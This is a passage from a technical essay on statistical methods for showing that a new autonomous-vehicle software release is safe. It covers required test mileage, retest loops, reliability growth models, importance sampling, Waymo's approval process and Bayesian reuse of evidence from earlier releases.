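Suppose that both releases drive the same number of miles in the same conditions. If they are equally safe, each injury is as likely to come from one as from the other, like a fair coin. If the new release has r times the old rate, the share of injuries that come from it will be q = r/(1 + r). That is 67 per cent for a doubled rate but only 54.5 per cent for a rise of a fifth. The test then amounts to deciding whether the coin is biased. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, the total number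 of events needed is approximately

N = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

If the rate doubles, the bracket is 7.3, so N is about 54. If the rate rises by 20 per cent, the bracket is 27.3, so N is about 750.

These counts are the same for any kind of event, but reaching them takes more miles when the event is rarer. At 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the old release causes 0.77 injuries per million miles and a new one twice as dangerous causes 1.54. Together they cause 2.31 injuries when each drives a million miles, so reaching 54 takes about 23 million miles per release. If the new release's injury rate is 20 per cent higher instead, the total is 1.69, and reaching 750 takes about 440 million miles per release. The table uses the 2013 rates for crashes and injuries and the 2024 rate for deaths, and its times assume that the new release drives 6 million miles a week.

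| Event | Miles per release to detect a doubling | Time | Miles per release to detect a 20% rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 9.5 million | 11 days | 180 million | 30 weeks |
| Reported injuries | 23 million | 4 weeks | 440 million | 74 weeks |
| Deaths | 1.5 billion | 5 years | 28 billion | 91 years |

A developer with a fleet this large can therefore detect a doubling of crashes or injuries within one six-week release cycle. By the same formula, the 36 million miles would also be enough to detect a rise of about 50 per cent in crashes or 80 per cent in injuries, but not 20 per cent in either. Detecting a 20 per cent rise in injuries would take 440 million miles, more than Waymo's whole published record. Even if the developer knew the old release's injury rate exactly, the new release would still have to drive about 215 million miles.

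The times also assume that the old release's miles are already in the bank, which means that it drove them in an earlier season and perhaps on different streets. Running both releases side by side, each on half of the fleet, removes that problem but doubles the wait. And injuries aren't quite independent events, since one bad crash can hurt four people. Counting crashes in which anyone was hurt is safer, though it leaves fewer events to count. (A sequential test can stop early when the difference is large.)

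### Retesting until the system passes

So far we have assumed that each release is tested once. In practice, a developer tests, finds a problem, fixes it and tests again, and this loop weakens the guarantee.

Suppose a system is exactly at the threshold for being unsafe and has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. Each time it fails, the developer makes a fix that doesn't improve safety and tests it again over new miles. The chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the developer keeps retesting, the system will eventually pass, after 20 attempts on average.

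The 40 per cent is a worst case. A system with twice the permitted failure rate has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing the zero-failure test on a single attempt, and about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Real fixes also tend to help, so a pass on the tenth attempt may well be deserved. But a lucky pass looks the same as a deserved one, and readers can't judge the result properly if the report leaves out the earlier failed attempts.

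One remedy is to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. With ten attempts, each gets 0.5 per cent, and the 3 in the mileage formula becomes ln(200), or 5.3. The distance the system must drive without a death then grows from 250 million miles to about 440 million.

The loop is expensive for good systems too. Suppose that a system causes deaths at half the human rate, that each death sends the developer back to zero, and that the fixes leave the rate where it was. If λ is the system's true rate and n the clean mileage required, the average total distance before it passes is

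(e^(λn) − 1) / λ

With n at 250 million miles, this comes to about 580 million miles, or nearly two years at 6 million miles a week. On average, three or four people would die before testers could show that a system twice as safe as human drivers is at least as safe as they are.

### Fly-fix-fly

Engineers have long called this loop fly-fix-fly: operate the system, fix whatever goes wrong, and operate it again until nothing does. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, treat it as an antipattern, a common form of argument that looks sound but isn't. The argument is that a system must be safe once engineers have fixed every failure they saw. Kane and colleagues point out that, by this reasoning, no failure ever counts against the system as long as somebody can offer an explanation for why it won't happen again.

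A fix can be trusted only if the engineers diagnosed the true cause of the failure, which is difficult when the fix consists of retraining a neural network. The fix must also not have introduced a new fault. Kane and colleagues call this fault reinjection, and argue that ruling it out by road testing alone means resetting the mileage to zero after every fix. They also allow for arguments that combine testing with rigorous engineering analysis.

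Even perfect repairs may barely lower the failure rate if most of the faults haven't shown up yet. For example, two systems might each fail ten times per million miles. The first has ten faults that each cause a failure once per million miles, and the second has 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once per 100 million miles. Each system drives 10 million miles and has about 100 failures, and the engineers then correctly fix every fault that appeared. They have almost certainly fixed all ten faults in the first system, so its failure rate drops to practically zero. In the second, they have fixed about 95 faults, and the rate drops from 10 per million miles to about 9.

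The developer can tell from the failure log which situation is more likely. If the same few causes keep recurring, the engineers have probably found most of the faults. If almost every failure has a new cause, most of the faults are still undiscovered. Kane and colleagues expect driving to be closer to the second case, with a long tail of rare problems.

Simulation makes each round of the loop much cheaper, but it has a similar problem. If engineers rerun the same 1,000 scenarios after each fix until all of them pass, they have adapted the software to those scenarios. Kane and colleagues cite the software tester Boris Beizer's "pesticide paradox", in which the bugs that survive are the ones the tests can't detect. A system might go from 950 passes to 1,000 and still fail 4 per cent of new scenarios drawn from the same streets. Keeping some scenarios hidden from the engineers gives an unbiased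 estimate of the failure rate, but only until the engineers start making fixes in response to the results.

### Reliability growth models

Restarting the count after every fix also ignores the fact that products under development usually get better. Reliability growth models are designed to use this trend. They treat the whole series of fixes as one improving process, so the miles driven by earlier versions help estimate the failure rate of the current one.

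The best-known model, Crow-AMSAA, comes from military equipment testing. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, applies a version of it to driving. Leaving out his adjustment for severity, the failure rate after t miles of testing is

rate = a × t^(−b)

Here a sets the initial level and b sets how fast the system improves. If b is zero, this is the constant-rate model again.

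Suppose a development programme sees 100 failures in its first million miles and another 100 in the next 3 million, which fits b = 0.5. The average over all 4 million miles is 50 failures per million. Under the model, the current rate is half that, 25 per million, because the average includes early failures from before the software improved. The same curve predicts a rate of one failure per million miles after a total of 2.5 billion miles.

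The predictions are extremely sensitive to b. In Perrone's example, which uses assumed values, a system needs 4 trillion miles of testing to reach one death per 100 million miles if b is 0.5, and about 10²¹ miles if b is 0.3. A developer could hardly estimate b from early data well enough to rule out either figure.

Real data don't always follow the curve, either. Jäger and colleagues fitted it to data from Waymo's test fleet on take-overs, in which the vehicle left autonomous mode and the test driver took control. Take-overs due to software problems became more frequent, then dropped off after about six months, so a curve that can only bend one way fitted them poorly. Take-overs due to perception problems showed no improvement. Their daily rate was almost flat after about 100 days, and their rate per mile rose at higher mileages. The researchers didn't know which software version each car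 was running, so they had to assume that all the cars received updates together.

Zhao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a downward trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. Safety depends on the failure rate after the latest update. In the example above, the curve predicts a failure every 40,000 miles. If the next release is three times worse, failures will occur about every 13,000 miles, and the engineers will notice within days. Deaths are much rarer, so a large fleet could drive for months before the data showed a problem. Growth models therefore work best for frequent events, which is why researchers usually fit them to take-overs. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, plan their tests around Waymo's take-over reports and treat the take-over rate as a proxy for reliability.

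Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's take-over data. They consider the forecasts useful for planning road tests but reject them as evidence of safety, because a take-over depends on the human as well as the machine. Test drivers sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, and sometimes miss a danger that passes by luck. As the system improves, they may also become less attentive or trust it more. For example, an early version might get into 100 dangerous situations per million miles, of which an alert driver catches 95. A later version might get into only 60, of which a more relaxed driver catches 50. Take-overs would have fallen by almost half, but the number of dangerous situations nobody caught would have doubled from 5 to 10. Zhao and colleagues add that treating the take-over rate as a safety score gives developers an incentive to reduce take-overs, whether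 or not the driving becomes safer.

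## Choosing what to re-test before a release

Even the largest fleet can't repeat the rare-event tests for every release, so developers try to catch a bad release before it reaches customers. They usually start with the cheapest checks and finish with the most realistic. They analyse what the change can affect, test the changed components, replay recorded drives, run closed-loop simulations, drive with a safety driver, and then decide whether to release. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo carries out most of these steps.

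### From the code change to the road

In change-impact analysis, engineers try to work out which parts of the vehicle's behaviour a change could alter. In a modular system, they can trace which components use the changed component's output. If they replace the traffic-light classifier, for example, they will start with the junction tests, because the planner uses the classifier's output at junctions and nothing in the parking code reads it. They can also compare the old and new outputs on a recorded drive. If the outputs are identical, arrive just as quickly and feed into deterministic software that hasn't changed, the car would have driven exactly as before, so the engineers don't need to simulate that drive again.

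A single network that runs from sensors to steering has no labelled intermediate output to compare, and retraining can change all of its weights at once, so the analysis can't rule out any situation from re-testing. Engineers can still compare the final trajectories of the old and new versions on recorded scenes and examine any differences, but they won't learn much about scenes they haven't recorded. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as black boxes that may fail in routine driving as well as in rare situations.

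Engineers who can't rule tests out can still choose which to run first. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) ranks tests by how close the old software came to breaking a requirement. For example, if a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front, a test in which the old software kept 21 metres would rank far above one in which it kept 60. The paper tries this on simulated cruise control and lane keeping, with five updates and 224 tests that took 59 hours in total. On average, engineers could save up to 3.3 hours and still find 78.8 per cent of the tests that failed after an update.

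Saving a few hours does not justify missing a fifth of the failures when deciding whether to release, although running the riskiest tests first does help engineers find failures sooner. The ranking works best when the old safety margins still predict how the updated software will behave, which is hard to know in advance for a retrained network.

Component tests come next. Engineers might run new perception software on labelled sensor data and discover that it misses more cyclists at night. These tests are fast, but they don't show how the components work together. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) notes that flaws in complex driving systems routinely occur where subsystems meet.

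Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, found such a flaw in OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. In simulation, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly gave the position of the car ahead as very uncertain. The planner didn't allow enough for that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither component had failed badly enough for a separate test to reveal the problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that separately verified components can still fail together if their assumptions are incompatible.

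Replaying recorded drives tests the complete software on real sensor data and shows where the new release would have chosen a different path. A recording can't show how other road users would have reacted to that path, so Waymo models their reactions. This turns the replay into a closed-loop simulation that starts from a real scene.

Closed-loop simulation also lets developers test situations that rarely appear in their logs. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests include thousands of scenarios in which the car must brake or swerve immediately, some inspired by crash databases. These tests can catch a bad sequence of decisions, but not a problem that depends on something missing from the simulator. Waymo checks some of the simulator's assumptions on a test track, for example that the simulated car brakes like the real one.

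Driving with a safety driver is the most realistic step, but it covers the fewest miles. In 100,000 miles, a fault that occurs once per 10,000 miles will almost certainly appear, but one that occurs once per million miles has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. When the safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next, so Waymo simulates it. Webb and colleagues believe that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information for a confident decision.

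### Comparing two releases on the same scenarios

Suppose a developer runs the old and new releases on the same 10,000 simulated scenarios. The old release fails 40 of them and the new one fails 30.

| | New release passes | New release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old release passes | 9,955 | 5 |
| Old release fails | 15 | 25 |

An unpaired test treats the old release's 40 failures and the new release's 30 as results from two separate sets of scenarios. The difference of 10 failures has a standard error of about √(40 + 30), or 8.4. If the releases were equally good, a difference at least this large in the new release's favour would occur about 12 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the new release is better.

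A paired test uses the fact that both releases faced the same scenarios. It ignores the 9,980 scenarios in which they had the same result, because these don't help to show which release is better. Of the other 20, the new release removed 15 failures and added 5. If the releases were equally good, each of the 20 would be as likely to be an added failure as a removed one, like a coin toss. The chance of 5 or fewer added failures is

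P(5 or fewer heads in 20 tosses) = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result depends on how many scenarios changed outcome, which the totals don't show. If the new release had removed 35 failures and added 25, the totals would still be 40 and 30, but the paired test would also give about 0.12.

The calculation assumes that a scenario gives the same result each time it is run with the same software. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* notes that simulators don't always do this. The developer can check this by running the old release twice. If the results differ on a dozen scenarios, much of the difference between the releases could be noise. The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If the new release removes fifteen failures that are all variants of one cut-in, where another car moves sharply into the lane, that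 is closer to one improvement than to fifteen.

Even if the new release is better on average, engineers need to review each of the five new failures. The test gives every scenario equal weight, but some are far more common on the road than others. If each of the 15 old failures arises once per 10 million miles and each of the five new ones arises once per million miles, the update would remove 1.5 failures per million miles and add 5. The new failures could also be more severe, for instance if the old release bumped into parked cars and the new one hits pedestrians.

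The five failures are also only a sample of the new failures that could occur. With five in 10,000 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, and most of the situations that cause them won't be in the test set. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to look for more of them. It identifies the root cause of one failure and generates variants of the scenario that could fail for the same reason. After an update, engineers can rerun the original scenario and its variants to see whether the fix removed the cause or works only in the original.

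### Simulating dangerous situations more often

A developer could estimate a failure rate by simulating scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road. For a good system, nearly all of these would be uneventful. If one scenario in a million leads to a failure, observing 50 failures would take about 50 million simulations.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then giving each result a smaller weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulated sample. After N simulations, the estimate is

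estimated failure probability = (1/N) × [w(x₁)f(x₁) + w(x₂)f(x₂) + … + w(x_N)f(x_N)]

where w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and f(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose sudden cut-ins make up one in 10,000 scenarios on the road, but the developer makes them half of a sample of 10,000. Each cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and every other scenario gets a weight of about 2. If the system fails in 50 of the 5,000 cut-ins and in none of the other scenarios, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. At that rate, a developer who sampled scenarios as often as they occur on the road would need about 50 million simulations, on average, to observe 50 failures.

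This example assumes that the developer already knows which conditions are dangerous. In their 2019 study of OpenPilot, Norden and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to search for them. They ran a batch of simulations, discarded the safest ones, made small random changes to copies of the rest, and repeated this until they reached failures. The probability of a failure is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level of danger to the next. A one-in-10,000 event could be split into four one-in-ten steps, each of which is easy to estimate.

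The test simulated OpenPilot on a highway with five other vehicles. A failure meant coming within 0.1 seconds of a collision, so the count includes some extreme near misses. OpenPilot failed in about one of every 10,000 ten-second simulations, or once per 1,250 miles. This isn't a crash rate for real users, because the simulated version lacked the radar in most OpenPilot cars and didn't model the driver-monitoring system. The researchers then trained a sampler on the failures they had found, and it needed about 100 times fewer simulations than ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision.

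Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. They made other vehicles perform dangerous manoeuvres more often than normal, then corrected the results for this. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

In separate tests of specific situations, Autoware passed only 6 of 14 scenario types. It failed 26 of 33 tests in which a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a crosswalk. The simulated laps revealed a fault that these tests had missed. At a small roundabout, if another car edged in at one particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The researchers reported this to the developers, who fixed it.

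Simple sampling is enough to show that a system that crashes every 330 miles is unsafe. More sophisticated sampling becomes more useful when crashes are rarer, but its results then depend more on where the tester looks for crashes.

### What carries over to the next release

The scenario model, p(x), mostly carries over to a new release, because the frequency of fog or sudden cut-ins doesn't depend much on the car's software. The existing sampling scheme, q(x), is a reasonable starting guess about where the new release might fail. The outcomes, f(x), don't carry over, so the developer has to run the scenarios again with the new software.

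Reusing the same sampled scenarios also lets the developer compare the old and new versions on each scenario while accounting for how often it occurs on the road. To estimate the change in failure probability, the developer adds up the weights of the scenarios that only the new version fails, subtracts the weights of those that only the old version failed, and divides by N, the number of sampled scenarios.

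The old sampling scheme can still miss failures the update has introduced. In the cut-in example, suppose the new release handles cut-ins exactly as before but now also fails in one of every 20,000 ordinary scenarios. The true failure probability rises from 1 to 51 per million. But the sample contains only 5,000 ordinary scenarios, so there is a 78 per cent chance that none of them triggers the new fault and the estimate stays at one per million. If one does trigger it, that failure has a weight of 2, and the estimate rises to about 200 per million, about four times the true value.

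This estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer who runs it once may get an estimate far from the true value.

The problem is worse if the old scheme never samples the situation in which the new release fails. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state that an unbiased estimate requires the sampling density, q(x), to be above zero wherever a failure is possible. One of their tests used a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but a common adaptive method learned to sample falls in only one direction. Over ten trials, the method's estimates were on average 54 per cent too low, with very little variation. A tester who saw such consistent results would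 probably have trusted them.

They also simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The common method's estimates were 22 per cent too low on average, while those from a new method that adapts its sampling to the situation at each moment were 2 per cent too low.

A developer can reduce the danger by starting a new search for failures with each release and by reserving many simulations for ordinary driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) instead searches for scenarios in which the updated system behaves better or worse than the original. This focuses testing on the effects of the update, including ones the engineers didn't expect. But finding new failures doesn't show how often they will happen on the road, so the developer still needs the scenario model and its weights to estimate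 that.

### Can simulated scenarios show that a release is safe?

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, raise several objections to how developers use scenario tests, including that the simulator may be wrong. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, while a harder one leads engineers to look for faults that don't exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four areas: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

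Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with crash records from Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality, and a similar mix of crash types. The match is encouraging, but the comparison mainly tests how simulated human drivers behave around one another, not around a robotaxi that behaves unusually.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the simulator's error by running comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator. In their invented example, a vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tester wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates differ by at most 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83 per cent. After engineers improve the simulator, it passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulations, finds near misses in 2.83 per cent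 of them and allows for a simulator error of 2 percentage points either way. This gives 90 per cent confidence that the true road rate is between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent.

However, the original 500 road scenarios by themselves give a range of about 2.1 to 4.7 per cent at the same confidence level, so the 50,000 simulations added nothing to what the tester knew about that release. They could be more valuable for the next release, which has no road results yet, but only if the simulator is just as accurate for the new software. A margin of 2 percentage points is also useless for estimating the rate of crashes that happen once in a million scenarios. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the simulator and the road can have similar failure rates but very different failures.

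Another objection is that scenario testing has no clear stopping point. A developer can test every category on a list without learning how much risk remains, because coverage doesn't measure how often the system will fail. Zhao and colleagues reply that testers should estimate the probability of failure in each category and weight it by the category's share of real driving, as in the earlier weighted-average formula. They could then stop when the remaining risk is acceptably low. This would answer the objection in principle, but it requires an accurate operational profile and many tests. By the 3/p rule, a target of one failure in a million scenarios requires 3 million representative scenarios without a failure.

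Finding more bugs doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once every 5,000 years on average. Fixing a hundred of these might help less than fixing one fault that often causes failures. Zhao and colleagues also compare scenario tests with random tests that sample situations as often as they occur in real driving, and find that neither is always better.

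Suppose a developer runs 100 scenario tests in each of 100 categories, and one category contains a fault that appears in 2 per cent of its situations. The scenario tests have an 87 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up only 0.1 per cent of real driving, 10,000 tests sampled at random from real driving would include about ten from that category and have an 18 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the category makes up 20 per cent, the random tests would include about 2,000 from it and almost certainly find the fault. The scenario tests would still have a 13 per cent chance of missing it, even though the fault would cause far more failures on the road. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test.

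### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò and colleagues set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to assess a release. Some cover how the vehicle drives, including its predicted crash rate, how well it avoids collisions and obeys traffic rules, how it behaves around pedestrians and cyclists, and whether it blocks traffic. Others cover the engineering, including cybersecurity, hazard analysis and whether Waymo has verified its safety requirements.

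Waymo predicts crash rates by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. It compares the predicted rates with a human benchmark and with earlier releases, at several levels of severity. In each collision-avoidance test scenario, it compares the system with a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human. It then grades the scenarios in groups, and each group has a minimum score. Under a separate criterion, engineers assess individual bugs by their cause, novelty and the worst harm they could plausibly do, which can reveal a serious new failure that a good group score could hide.

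The evidence includes tests of the new release and road data from earlier releases that Waymo considers still relevant. Each evaluation method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that narrowly misses. When the board approves a release, it also limits mileage and how quickly the release reaches the fleet.

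No criterion automatically takes priority over the others, though Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked an entire deployment. They say Waymo combines the results by judgement because nobody can yet add up all the different risks in one calculation. That seems reasonable, given how uncertain many of the estimates are. But the paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a release could be than its predecessor and still pass.

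The earliest release covered by Waymo's recall over stopped school buses came out on 20 August 2025, a few months after the paper. It presumably went through this review, which includes compliance with traffic rules. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests lacked scenes that would have revealed the problem or the board saw it and misjudged it.

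## Reusing evidence from the previous version

Waymo's safety review counts road data from earlier releases if the company considers the data still relevant. How much weight the older data should get is usually a matter of judgement. Several researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have tried to calculate it instead. Their results depend heavily on how sure the developer is that the new release is no worse than the old one.

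### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

A complete Bayesian prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, but nobody has evidence for that much detail. Assessors often pick a standard distribution because it makes the mathematics easy, and so make assumptions they never intended.

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below a certain level. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs. The method finds the lowest confidence that any of them produces when updated with the test results. Anyone who accepts the stated beliefs and the model of driving should then have at least that much confidence in the system.

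In their 2020 paper on operational testing, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to deaths. The assessor has to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The engineering goal is 100 times stricter, at about one death per 9 billion miles. Before the vehicle drives on public roads, the assessor states a probability, θ, that it already meets this goal.

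With no deaths in the test, the worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at the engineering goal, which is the highest rate that the stated belief allows. It puts the rest just above the human rate, because a vehicle that only just misses the target is the hardest kind of bad vehicle to expose by driving. If p is the human rate and ε the engineering goal, then after n miles without a death

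odds that the vehicle meets the target = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 90 per cent, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the clean miles need to raise them by a factor of only 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the classical rule. If θ is 10 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 9, and reaching 19 to 1 takes 476 million miles.

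| Prior confidence in the engineering goal (θ) | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row follows from the formula and shows that the saving comes from the assessor's prior confidence, θ. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no further testing, so the method's reliability depends on how well θ is justified.

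Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, among those that engineers verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long service. The assessor would lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it after failure-free simulation. The researchers think that a simple safety subsystem, separate from the learned software, offers the best hope of a high θ. But such subsystems are hard to build for cars, and it is bold to be 90 per cent confident that an untested vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers.

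The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the vehicle drives without a death, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below that goal. The worst-case prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them produces answers that are too optimistic.

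By the theorem's formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical test that allows one failure needs about 435 million. The increase is this large because the theorem also assumes a lower limit on any vehicle's death rate. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. After a death, the worst prior puts the good vehicle at that limit, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts as very strong evidence that the vehicle is bad. Raising the limit to one death per 10¹² miles would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles, although no road test could distinguish the two limits.

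### Carrying miles from release A to release B

The same paper extends the method to a change of software. Call the old release A and the new one B. Each has its own unknown death rate, so the prior now covers pairs of rates. The assessor still states θ, the confidence that A meets the engineering goal. They also state φ, the confidence that B's rate is no higher than A's. (The mathematics is identical if A and B are the same software in two different cities.)

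Again the method looks for the prior that gives the least confidence in B. Provided that θ and φ add up to more than 1, it has three points:

| Possibility | A's death rate | B's death rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are good | At the engineering goal | At the engineering goal | θ + φ − 1 |
| Both are bad | Just above the human rate | Just above the human rate | 1 − θ |
| The update did harm | Almost zero | Just above the human rate | 1 − φ |

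Miles driven without incident by the previous release, A, make it less likely that both A and the updated release, B, are unsafe. Only B's own miles can rule out a harmful update, because A would have driven just as cleanly whether or not the update was harmful.

If θ is 90 per cent and φ is 80 per cent, the three probabilities are 70, 10 and 20 per cent. If A then drives 69 million miles without a death, the 10 per cent probability shrinks by about half relative to the other two. Confidence in B rises only from 70 to 74 per cent, so the rest of the evidence has to come from B itself.

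The table gives the results for three values of φ. The final column applies the same formula with no miles on A.

| Confidence that B is no worse (φ) | Confidence in B before any driving | Confidence in B after 69 million clean miles on A | Further clean miles B needs for 95% | Miles B would need without A's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 19 million | 79 million |
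| 80% | 70% | 74% | About 170 million | 194 million |

Zhao and colleagues take their figure of about 170 million miles from their graph; the formula gives 177 million. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes this as the mileage needed to show that the vehicle is 100 times safer than people. The calculation uses the human rate as its limit, and no amount of driving would support the stricter claim.

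A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week would cover 19 million miles in just over three weeks and 170 million in about 28 weeks. If each release lasts six weeks, B can finish in time only if φ is at least about 98 per cent.

### Why B can need more miles than A did

If φ is 80 per cent, B needs about 170 million miles, but A needed only 69 million starting with no driving data. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't throw away A's record and test B from scratch.

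Zhao and colleagues reply that the two calculations begin with different beliefs. The assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that A met the engineering goal, but has said only that B is probably no worse than A. In the worst case, this leaves the assessor with 70 per cent confidence in B at the start. A system with that starting confidence needs 194 million miles, and A's record reduces this by only about 17 million.

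Testing B from scratch in 69 million miles requires 90 per cent confidence in B itself. If the developer has separate evidence for that confidence, such as B having passed the same verification as A, the assessor should include it. Otherwise the 69-million-mile test relies on confidence that applied to A. The comparison still shows how quickly miles driven on A lose their value as φ falls. With φ at 99 per cent, 69 million miles on A reduce the testing B needs by about 60 million miles. With φ at 80 per cent, the reduction is about a quarter of that.

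If θ and φ add up to 1 or less, the theorem gives no confidence in B at all, whatever either release has driven.

### When success on A counts against B

Under the theorem, more clean miles on A reduce the number that B needs, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, further clean miles on A increase the number B needs without limit.

Suppose that A drives 10 billion miles without a death. A vehicle exactly at the engineering goal would have a 34 per cent chance of doing this, and an almost perfect vehicle would be practically certain to. In the worst-case prior, A is at the engineering goal if both releases are good and almost perfect if the update did harm. A's record is therefore about three times as likely if the update did harm, so it lowers the assessor's confidence that B is as safe as A.

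With φ at 80 per cent, B's requirement is lowest, at about 161 million miles, when A has driven roughly 360 million. It then rises to about 258 million by the time A reaches 10 billion. With φ at 99 per cent, B needs no testing from the time A has driven about 93 million clean miles until A passes 14 billion. No fleet is near 14 billion miles, so for a well-supported φ the rise in B's requirement hardly matters in practice. But it does suggest that the premise is missing something.

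Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, identify a problem with inferring a new system's safety from its predecessor's record. In a hypothetical case, system B replaces system A and is built to the same requirements with stricter methods. Industry records show that in 90 per cent of random pairings of the two types, the B-type system is at least as safe. If this particular A turns out to be superb, the chance that B is at least as safe is lower than 90 per cent, just as a good student is less likely to beat the best student in the country than to beat an average one.

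If B is instead A with an extra, independent monitor that can stop the car, every situation in which B fails is one in which A would have failed too. However good A turns out to be, B should be at least as good, unless the engineers made a mistake in adding the monitor. The 2022 paper calls this unconditional improvement, meaning that φ stays the same whatever A's true failure rate is.

Under this premise the odd effects disappear. In the paper's example, confidence in B rises steadily as A succeeds, and as A's record grows without limit it approaches

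φ e^(−εm) / (φ e^(−εm) + (1 − φ) e^(−pm))

where m is the number of clean miles that B has driven. If B hasn't driven at all, this is just φ. So a perfect record for A can never make the assessor more confident in an untested B than they are in the update. For example, if φ is 92 per cent, B still needs about 47 million clean miles to reach 95 per cent. That is an improvement on 69 million, but a modest one for an unlimited record on A. The theorem covers only this limiting case, so it doesn't say how many miles on A would come close to it.

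The extra-monitor example also simplifies real driving. A monitor that stops the car when nothing is wrong can cause a rear-end collision that A would have avoided, in which case B's failures are no longer a subset of A's. Retraining a neural network fits the premise even less well, since the new network usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that developers also change vehicles to improve performance, which need not make them safer. For example, a new release might merge more assertively to save time.

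### Winter evidence for summer driving

In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the approach to their seasonal example. The vehicle has a clean record in autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to use that record as evidence for spring and summer.

The study counts scenarios rather than miles, and its target is at most one failure per 1,000 scenarios. The assessor starts out 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence that the vehicle meets the summer target is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent. Further winter driving adds little, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. The study estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios can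 replace about 120 summer ones.

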